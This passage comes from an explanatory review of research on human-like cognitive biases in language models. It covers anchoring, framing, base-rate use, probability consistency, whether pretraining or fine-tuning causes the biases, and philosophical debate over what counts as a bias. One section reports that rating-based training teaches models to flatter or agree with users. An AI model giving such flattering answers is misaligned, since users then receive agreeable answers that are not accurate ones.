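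Across the four families, newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs and less rational ones about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten belief questions right, and its successor got all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four. The preference result is based on only six questions, and newer models may have recognised some of the belief questions, which come from well-known papers.

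Bini and colleagues also used a forecasting task that is closer to real economic decisions, and that a model couldn't answer from memory. It uses a series of numbers in which each value depends on the one before:

next value = constant + ρ × current value + random noise

If ρ is close to 1, a high value tends to be followed by another high one, while at 0 the current value doesn't help predict the next. People forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect recent highs and lows to last longer than they do. The smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, made the same error. The larger ones forecast as if ρ were close to its true value one step ahead, but made the same error as people at five steps. Telling them the form of the equation made their one-step forecasts worse, though it makes no difference to people's.

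Prompts mostly failed to correct the models. Bini and colleagues told the models to answer as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. Adding a summary of the known human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20. Describing a mistake may have made the models more likely to make it. Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but the four-step procedure was also long and did much less harm.

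### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

Bini's study used non-reasoning models released between 2022 and 2024. Kraishan's study, from October 2026, tested whether longer reasoning makes models released in 2025 or later less biased. It gave seven models 30 vignettes from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, in 12,350 calls.

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran with reasoning on and off. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so their counterparts were the related models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The reasoning models ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

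Anchoring was the only bias with a positive score, meaning a shift in the human direction. It appeared in every model, with scores ranging from +0.11 in Qwen3's thinking version to +0.20 in Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking.

| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 0.037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 |
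| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0.256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 0.256 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the bias had no effect, adjusted for Kraishan's six tests. Only anchoring and framing are reliable by the usual threshold of 0.05. The other negative scores are suggestive at best, though the scores for escalation, confirmation and loss aversion were negative in all seven models.

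The main weakness is that each bias is tested with only five vignettes. If each vignette were equally likely to shift either way, all five would shift in the same direction 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, so even a unanimous result couldn't pass the 5% significance threshold on a simple count of directions. More calls don't solve this, because they repeat the same five vignettes. Something unusual about a vignette could also affect every model in the same way, so the choice of vignettes alone could make all seven models agree on a direction, although Kraishan argues that it would not.

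There is also a reason to doubt the negative signs. Malberg and colleagues multiply the direction factor k by the control answer minus the treatment answer. Kraishan multiplies it by the treatment answer minus the control answer. Suppose k is +1 and a model's answer falls from option 5 in the control to option 3 in the treatment, on a seven-option scale:

Malberg and colleagues: (5 − 3) / 5 = +0.40

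Kraishan: (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33

The averages for framing were +0.41 in the older study and −0.336 in the newer one. If Kraishan used the benchmark's values of k unchanged, the "reversed" framing effect could be the ordinary human one with the wrong sign. Anchoring might be unaffected, because the benchmark also has a longer formula that measures how far each answer is from a reference value, such as an anchor.

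Kraishan does say that positive scores always mean the human direction, so the analysis may have allowed for this. Kraishan notes that a model that maximised expected value would produce the negative score on loss aversion, which suggests that the sign is right at least there. Kraishan explains the difference from the older study by newer models, different sampling and the small set of vignettes. The framing reversal is not safe to rely on until someone checks the signs against the raw answers.

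The findings about reasoning use the size of the shift, so they don't depend on its sign. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than the models they were compared with in all four families, but the average difference was only 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned for longer.

However, none of the models reasoned for very long. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens with a limit of 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 118 regardless of the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The study therefore shows that a few hundred to a few thousand tokens of reasoning didn't help on these vignettes, but it didn't test much longer reasoning.

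Knipper and colleagues report more encouraging results, concluding that reasoning models resist framing better but show no comparable gain on other biases. The improvement looks broader in their own figures. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave fewer biased answers on all eight biases than Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer. It gave biased answers 18% of the time on framing, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B, and 41% of the time on representativeness, compared with 60%. The gap was much smaller on anchoring, where the rates were 22% and 28%. The two models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before answering, so Kraishan's comparisons within Claude and GPT-5.1 are a cleaner test of reasoning itself.

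Kraishan also tried telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the original effect. With so few vignettes, this could be chance (p = 0.057).

### Judging probabilities

Most of these tests offer a fixed set of options, but asking for probabilities can reveal errors that multiple-choice questions miss. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026), Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills checked whether GPT-5's estimates obeyed the rules of probability. For example, "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, and the probabilities of A and "not A" must add up to 100%. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives the study's violation rates as 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people.

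GPT-5 was clearly more consistent than people, but it still broke the rules in nearly one case in five. GPT-4 and the three other large models in Bini's table are much older and never committed the conjunction fallacy, but they only had to answer one famous question. GPT-5 had to produce many estimates that were consistent with each other. Consistent estimates can also be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening satisfies the second rule perfectly, but the forecasts are useless.

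*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models judge likelihoods that can't be calculated, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. At least 25 people rated each of 210 inferences from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each one 30 times. The models agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, even where the typical human rating was there. GPT-5 showed this tendency least.

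The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. This comparison is less fair, because it compares 30 answers from one model with answers from about 30 different people, and one person asked 30 times would probably give less varied answers too. The missing middle ratings are more worrying, because a model that turns "perhaps" into "probably" will mislead a user who needs to know how uncertain something is. However, this test can't show which ratings were correct.

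Forecasts of real events can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Good forecasting depends heavily on using base rates, so bots that neglected them as badly as the subjects in the cab problem would be unlikely to do this well. But two teams can earn the same score while making different errors, so the tie doesn't show that the bots are free of bias or that they share the professionals' biases.

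### Models released in late 2026

Jhang's November 2026 study tests much newer models than the other studies, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with the small open model Qwen3-8B. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

For anchoring, Jhang took factual questions with known answers and set one anchor 1.5 times too high and another 1.5 times too low. The prompt said that the anchor came from an unrelated random number generator, so a model had no reason to treat it as a hint. The measure was:

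anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For example, if the true answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. A model that answered 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one would have an index of 0.18.

The average anchoring index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, so its answers almost copied the anchors. The index was small for gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These small values are consistent with Kraishan's finding that anchoring persists, because Jhang's questions have factual answers. gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of them correctly that Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for both. A manager deciding how much to spend on advertising has no fact to recall, so an anchor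 can influence the answer more.

When people learn how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. The new models did not show this hindsight bias on average. Jhang told them the outcome, then asked them to ignore it and give the probability they would have predicted. On average, gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they hadn't been told it, possibly because they overcorrected for a bias they didn't have.

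Jhang found no confirmed preference for the status quo or for a default option, though this doesn't rule out a small one. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high-effort setting followed the conjunction rule. The models followed it slightly better, by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points, when they estimated the related probabilities together than in separate conversations.

When a prompt states all the numbers clearly, current models make few of the errors that people make in the cab problem. Jhang wrote 24 new scenarios with the same structure as that problem, giving a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the accuracy of a test. In the trial run, every model came so close to the answers from Bayes' rule that Jhang stopped testing for base-rate neglect. The models can't have memorised the answers, because the scenarios were new.

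Models don't always use base rates well, however. In a small follow-up, Jhang put the numbers into stories and asked for a direct estimate. Qwen3-8B, which had been nearly perfect on the clearly laid out problems, was off by an average of 30 percentage points, and the older GPT-4o mini by 11. GPT-4o mini's error fell to about 6 points when it was made to write out the base rate, the effect of the evidence and then the answer. The follow-up used only four stories per condition and didn't test gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

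Published tests generally lag well behind the models that people use. The newest models in Bini and colleagues' January 2026 paper were from 2024. Imannezhad and colleagues published their results on GPT-5 in March 2026, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Jhang's study had almost no lag, but none of its models was its developer's strongest. It also didn't test loss aversion or choices between gambles, where Bini and colleagues found that models became more like people as they improved.

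## Which stage of training produces the biases

A human-like error in a language model could come from the text it learned in pretraining, from the examples and ratings that developers used to fine-tune it, from chance during training, or from the way the network processes text. Testing finished models can't separate these causes, so researchers have to compare models that share one factor and differ in the others.

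### Before and after fine-tuning

The simplest comparison is between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned versions. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for three model families, testing belief bias and two biases in choice. One of the choice biases is the decoy effect, in which people become more likely to choose a product when an option clearly worse than it is added.

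The other was the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The $4,000 gamble has the higher average payoff both times ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000).

The bias score for the certainty effect is how much more often the model picks the $3,000 when the payout is guaranteed than when it is not. For belief bias, the score is how much more often the model judges an argument correctly when common knowledge points to the right answer than when the argument uses invented words.

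| Model | Fine-tuning | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instructions and human ratings | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
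| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning either introduces these biases or amplifies them, but they did not determine which. The GPT models got better at logic as their belief bias grew, so the fine-tuned versions were not simply worse at reasoning.

The pretrained models may have scored low only because they weren't answering the questions. A model that ignores the content of the options can't show a human bias in choosing between them, and GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, regardless of its content. The researchers used every possible order of the options, so a model with this habit picks each of two options half the time and each of three options a third of the time. Adding a decoy would therefore give it a score of 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. GPT-3's two decoy scores were −0.15 and −0.17.

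Results from Mistral suggest that the tendency may already have been present before fine-tuning. When the prompt included a few unrelated examples to show the format, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, the pretrained model's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's score without examples. The other pretrained models still scored low with examples, so this is evidence about one model and one bias. But Dasgupta and colleagues found belief bias in Chinchilla, which was also a pretrained model.

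### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with an experiment they call cross-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both its own original fine-tuning dataset and the other's. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single question and answer. If the fine-tuning data produce the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases, but if pretraining produces them, the similarity should be between versions of the same pretrained model.

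They chose OLMo and T5 because fine-tuning had moved some of the two models' scores in opposite directions. On belief bias for valid arguments, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to +0.50. On invalid arguments both rose, OLMo to 0.53 and T5 to 0.39. A model that accepts almost every argument made of invented words can score only slightly above zero on valid arguments but far above zero on invalid ones. That would fit OLMo's results, so the opposite signs don't necessarily mean that T5 is biased toward believable conclusions and OLMo against them.

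The researchers trained each of the four combinations with three different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and some of the starting values. They scored each of the resulting 12 models on 32 biases: the 30 from Malberg and colleagues, the certainty effect, and belief bias on valid arguments. They treated each model's 32 scores as a vector and used the distance between two vectors to measure how much the models' biases differ.

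| How the models are grouped | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when models are about as close to the other group as to their own. Grouping by pretrained model scored significantly higher than shuffled labels, but grouping by fine-tuning data did not. With a more detailed vector of 6,000 scores, one for each scenario, both groupings were significant, with silhouette scores of 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for fine-tuning data. A clustering algorithm given no information about the models' training split them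 by pretrained model with two exceptions.

A model's pretraining predicts its biases better than its fine-tuning data do, but neither predicts them well. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. However, the biases of two models with the same pretraining were only 11% closer together than those of two models with different pretraining. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.104, on a scale where 0 means no clear grouping and 1 means a very clear one.

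The average also hides differences between biases, as three of the clearest cases show:

| Bias (mean of three seeds) | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |

All six OLMo models scored higher on framing than all six T5 models, whatever their fine-tuning data. All six models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher on loss aversion than all six fine-tuned on Flan. One such pattern among 32 biases could be a coincidence, but it is still a reason not to assume that every bias has the same origin.

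### How much is chance

Some of the differences between models come from random variation in training rather than from either source. The three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 differ only in their random seed, yet they scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on preference for the status quo. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were all 45% or 46%. Averaging over seeds helps, but the averages still correlated only moderately with the scores of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A before-and-after comparison that uses one training run of each model, as in *Instructed to Bias*, can therefore show a difference that is due to chance rather than fine-tuning. Chance is unlikely to explain that paper's main result, because certainty and belief scores rose in all three model families.

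The cross-tuning experiment has two weaknesses. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues trained a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter fine-tuning leaves more of the pretrained model intact, which favours their conclusion. Their T5 models trained on Flan averaged only 0.10 on belief bias for valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5.

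The other weakness is that OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from. Any of these differences could explain why the biases group by pretrained model, so the grouping doesn't show that human writing is their source.

A check on Llama 2 and Mistral avoids some of these problems. The two models are more alike in design, and outside groups had already fine-tuned all their parameters on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. Grouping by pretrained model again gave a higher silhouette score than grouping by fine-tuning data (0.096 against 0.014). But the check covered only six models, which can be split into two groups of three in just ten ways. Even if grouping by pretrained model scored highest of the ten, that would happen by chance 10% of the time, so the check supports the main result but can't confirm it.

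### Biases that appear in the chatbot version

Moral dilemmas provide the best evidence that fine-tuning matters. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing over acting.

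The models also had a bias towards answering "no". For example, one version of a dilemma asks whether you leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and another asks whether you stay on the call. Answering "no" to both is contradictory. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the average effect of such rewording on everyday dilemmas as 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

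Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Cheung and colleagues concluded that both biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

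The pretrained version might have looked unbiased because, like GPT-3, it wasn't following the questions. Centaur was fine-tuned on people's answers to questions in experiments, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Centaur also shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases, so something specific to chatbot training must be responsible. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

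A bias towards "no" could mean that a model tends to reject proposals, that it favours the word "no", or that it favours whichever option comes last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by varying the wording, order and labels of the answers in 20 dilemmas. It tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and used scales from −1 to +1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, at −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the last option. When the answers were labelled A and B instead, the model did not clearly favour rejecting the proposal. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an overall bias of only −0.08, but it favoured approval by 0.42 when the labels were neutral. The "no" bias that Cheung and colleagues found may therefore have been partly a bias towards the word itself, which developers would have had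 no reason to teach.

### How both findings can be right

*Instructed to Bias* and Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, while the cross-tuning experiment compared fine-tuned models with each other to find what best predicts the differences between them. The results don't necessarily conflict, because fine-tuning could strengthen a bias in every model while leaving the differences from pretraining in place.

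The mathematics of training on human ratings shows how. Developers reward a model for answers that people would rate highly, but usually also penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward/β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose one pretrained model gives a biased answer 60% of the time and another gives it 20% of the time, and fine-tuning on the ratings triples the odds of that answer in both. The first model goes from odds of 1.5 to 4.5, or 82%, and the second from 0.25 to 0.75, or 43%. Fine-tuning increases the bias in each model, but the difference between them comes from pretraining, so researchers could blame either stage depending on which models they compared. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*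 (2023) makes the related point that biases from internet text can persist through fine-tuning because the pretrained model so strongly influences the final one.

This formula doesn't apply to training on Flan or Tulu-2, because there the model learns to imitate examples instead of being trained to maximize a reward. But that training also starts from the pretrained model and changes it a limited amount, so a similar pattern is plausible.

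The account fits the certainty effect in Mistral well, because the pretrained model showed the bias once it could follow the format. It fits the "no" bias less well, because Cheung and colleagues didn't find that bias in people or in the pretrained Llama. Chatbot training may have created it, and the main cross-tuning experiment can't rule this out because it included no model trained on human ratings.

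### What raters pass on

Ratings can pass on to a model preferences that the raters don't know they have. One is a preference for familiar text, which reduces the variety of models' answers. *Verbalized Sampling* calls this preference typicality bias.

The formula above shows why a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of α × log(probability before training) because the more common wording feels more natural. Then:

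probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^(1 + α/β)

If the pretrained model uses the two wordings 60% and 40% of the time and α equals β, the trained model uses them 69% and 31% of the time. If α is four times β, the split becomes 88% to 12%. By the same arithmetic, ratings would strengthen a reasoning error if the wrong answer was the more familiar one. This is an extrapolation, because *Verbalized Sampling* is about variety, not errors such as anchoring.

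Other evidence points to the rating stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work showing that a model's output stayed varied when it was trained to imitate examples but became less varied when it was trained on preferences. After the preference training, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, though that isn't a fault if the answer is right. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training after pretraining made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when judging other texts. The raters' taste seems to affect what a model writes much more than what it rates highly.

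Raters have other habits that the model can learn. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the opening of an answer disproportionately affects its rating, and people reward answers that flatter or agree with them.

Some errors arise after people have rated the answers. Developers often train a second model, the preference model, to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. When *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied one superficial feature of an answer at a time, the preference models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of cases. The models had exaggerated accidental patterns in the ratings, so a chatbot trained on their scores could acquire a bias that most raters would have rejected.

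### Order effects that owe nothing to psychology

The order in which information is presented often influences both people and language models. In models, the architecture may be part of the cause. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists architecture as one of three root causes of cognitive bias, along with pretraining text and human ratings. It cites causal masking, a rule in most language models that lets each word draw on the words before it but not those after it.

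A small calculation shows how this can favour early words. Suppose a prompt has three words, and each position takes an equal average of every word it can see. After one layer of processing, the third position contains a third of each word. The first position contains only the first word, and the second contains half of each of the first two. A second layer averages these three mixtures, so the third position now contains:

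first word: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 61%

second word: (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 28%

third word: (1/3)/3 = 11%

The first word dominates even though the calculation doesn't depend on the words' meanings or on any training text. Real models learn which words to attend to instead of averaging them equally, and each position also keeps a direct copy of its own content. The calculation therefore shows a bias toward the first word that training has to counteract, but not how a finished model behaves.

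Finished models differ in whether they favour the first or the last option. GPT-3 favoured the last. In Huang's yes/no questions, the Gemini models leaned towards the first option and Claude models mostly towards the last. Changing the labels could reverse the preference within a single model. These models' developers haven't published their designs in full, but causal masking alone is unlikely to explain effects that differ so much.

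In the anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues, the anchor always comes before the question. A model that gives early text too much weight will therefore appear to show human anchoring, even if it never learned the bias from people. Putting the anchor after the question in half the prompts would help to separate the two causes.

### What older models can tell us about current ones

The models in the cross-tuning experiment have between 7 and 11 billion parameters and are several years old. Developers now train their models for much longer after pretraining, partly through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later stages could therefore have more influence than they had over OLMo and T5. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining can have a lasting effect on a model's biases, but it doesn't show how large that effect is in GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders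 can't repeat it on those models because it requires the pretrained versions, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't release.

Huang's results, from July 2026, suggest that how a bias shows up is still easy to change in newer models. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards a particular answer word persisted. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for approval fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort increased, while its overall yes–no bias hardly changed. Neither result shows which stage of training produced these biases. To find out, someone would need to repeat the cross-tuning experiment on a large, recent open model, with several random seeds and with human ratings as a separate stage. The answer would help developers decide whether to correct a bias in the pretraining text or later.

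## What standard makes a response biased

Before developers can correct a bias, they need a standard for deciding which responses are errors. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad argues that researchers have often used a poor one. Thorstad is cautiously optimistic, holding that many of the biases researchers report in language models are absent, badly defined or even desirable, but that some are real and worth reducing.

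Thorstad gives framing effects as an example of a genuine bias. Talboy and Fuller asked three chatbots to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened to kill 600 people, describing the outcomes once as lives saved and once as deaths. All three chatbots changed their choice when the wording changed, although a later version of one, Google's Bard, did not. Both descriptions gave the same facts, so the chatbots had no good reason to switch.

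Thorstad's full paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, defends models against three other charges of bias. It counts a model's response as biased only if the same response from a person would be biased.

### Logic or probability?

One charge of bias comes from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, D, F, 3 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that every D has a 3 on the other side. People often turn over the 3 instead of the logically correct 7, and the language model Chinchilla did the same.

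Thorstad relies on a 1994 account by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who think people treat the task as a question about probability. On this account, people want to know whether D and 3 are connected at all, and they turn over the cards that should reduce their uncertainty most.

Suppose a tenth of all cards have a D and a fifth have a 3, and you think it equally likely that the rule holds or that letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule holds, half of the cards showing a 3 have a D on the back, compared with a tenth if letters and numbers are unrelated. For cards showing a 7, the figures are zero and a tenth. Turning over the 3 therefore distinguishes the two possibilities better than turning over the 7. On average, turning over the D gives 0.61 bits of information, the 3 gives 0.15, the 7 gives 0.05 and the F gives 0.01.

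This depends on D and 3 being rare. If half of the cards had a D and 60% had a 3, the 7 would be worth 0.31 bits and the 3 only 0.09. Some of the support for Oaksford and Chater's account comes from experiments in which people's choices changed with such frequencies. The same test would be useful for a language model, which might choose the 3 simply because the rule mentions it. If so, it would keep choosing the 3 however common the letters and numbers were.

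The logical standard also has a good case here, because the rule allows no exceptions and nothing on the back of the 3 card could break it. Someone checking a rule like this, such as a safety regulation, needs the logical answer.

Thorstad defends belief bias in a similar way. A believable conclusion is more likely to be true, so someone who reasons about probabilities should favour an argument that reaches one. Thorstad also points out that Chinchilla's belief bias almost disappeared after five rounds of practice with logical answers, which suggests that the model could reason logically but had not treated the question as one about logic. Without that practice, however, the model would still give the wrong answer to a user who asks whether an argument is valid.

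### Learning that most drugs don't interact

The second alleged bias is availability bias. In 2023 Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to label descriptions of pairs of drugs. Four labels were for different kinds of statement about an interaction, and the fifth, "negative", meant the drugs did not interact. In the dataset, 85.2% of the labels were negative. Lin and Ng then replaced every medical term with "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model, given no information about the drugs, would use each label 20% of the time, and they counted any departure from that as bias.

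Lin and Ng's measure treats a 20% share of negatives as unbiased, so a model that matched the true frequency exactly would have a bias of 65 percentage points. Thorstad objects that a model that has seen mostly negative examples should expect more of them, which follows from Bayes' rule when the base rate is the only evidence. The 20% is also arbitrary, because merging the four interaction labels into one would raise it to 50%.

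Thorstad is right about the standard, but the results are less tidy than the paper suggests:

| Training examples | Bias score (distance from 20%) | Implied share of "negative" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% |

Thorstad concludes that the model, if anything, relied too little on what it had learned about frequencies. That fits the fully trained model, which answered "negative" 72% of the time when the true rate was 85%. But after 100 examples, the model answered "negative" 98% of the time. Even that might not be an error, because which result is best depends on what the answers are for. If the model has to give one label, "negative" is the best answer every time, just as "green" is for every cab in the cab problem. If its answers are meant to show how common each label is, it should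 say "negative" 85% of the time.

The model could still misuse the base rate. Even without the drug names, "N/A increases the effect of N/A" clearly describes an interaction. A model that labelled this sentence negative would be letting the base rate outweigh the evidence, just as the woman at the Cosmos Club let a base rate outweigh the evidence of a man's suit. The dataset's frequencies also may not match those in a hospital, where doctors are more likely to ask about a pair of drugs if they already suspect a problem.

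*Metacognitive Myopia in LLMs* (2024) supports this opposing view. It argues that earlier explanations blame training data and human annotators too much, and it looks for the causes of bias in how models process information. In psychology, metacognitive myopia means using information without considering how it was collected. A model could learn the dataset's frequencies perfectly and still be wrong to apply them in the hospital.

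### Copying faulty code

The third alleged bias is anchoring. In 2022 Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt tested two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, on 164 programming problems. Each prompt described a function in English and gave examples of inputs with their correct outputs. Before each prompt, they added a wrong solution that began with up to eight lines of the correct program and then introduced an error, such as printing a value instead of returning it. With this addition, the models solved fewer problems and tended to copy the wrong lines.

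Thorstad replies that using an anchor is a bias only if the anchor is irrelevant or gets too much weight. Buyers offer more for a house with a higher asking price, which is reasonable because the price carries information about the house. The added code was also informative, since part of it was correct. Codex and CodeGen had learned mostly from helpful prompts, so they had no more reason to treat a prompt as deliberately misleading than readers have to treat a research paper as fraudulent.

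This explains why the models gave weight to the wrong lines, but not why they kept them. A function that only prints its answer can't match examples in which the function returns it, so the prompt contained enough evidence to reject those lines. Programmers often ask for help with faulty code, and a useful model has to detect the mistakes. Thorstad is right that Jones and Steinhardt didn't prove overuse, because they didn't work out how much weight the added code deserved. Overuse is still the more likely explanation.

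The defence fails completely for Jhang's anchoring test, because Qwen3-8B stayed close to anchors that the prompt had described as random, and a person who did that would be biased under Thorstad's own standard.

### When a shortcut is worth taking

Thorstad's optimism comes from a tradition called bounded rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon began. Simon objected to judging people against an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. A more recent version, resource rationality, holds that a heuristic is rational if it makes the best use of the time and memory a person has. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the standard as a formula. A rational thinker chooses the computation c that maximises:

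(expected value of the action that looks best after c) − (cost of c)

Anchoring shows how this can excuse an error. Asked when George Washington was first elected president, many people start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust upwards. They typically stop at about 1786 or 1787, a little short of the correct answer, 1789.

Suppose someone estimates a date by starting from 1776, which is 13 years off, and adjusting in steps that each halve the remaining error. Each step of thinking adds one point to a penalty, as does each year of error that remains at the end. Three steps leave an error of 1.6 years and a total penalty of 4.6 points, compared with 5.25 for two steps and 4.8 for four. Three steps is therefore the best choice, even though it leaves the answer too close to 1776. If each step added only a tenth of a point, the best choice would be seven steps, and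 the error would shrink to about a tenth of a year.

Machines can often do more computation than people can. Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three limits: people live short lives, have only one brain each, and can't copy what one brain has learned directly into another. These limits mostly don't apply to computers in the same way. Someone speaking without a break would need more than 5,000 years to get through the text that GPT-3 learned from, and engineers can copy what one system has learned to another.

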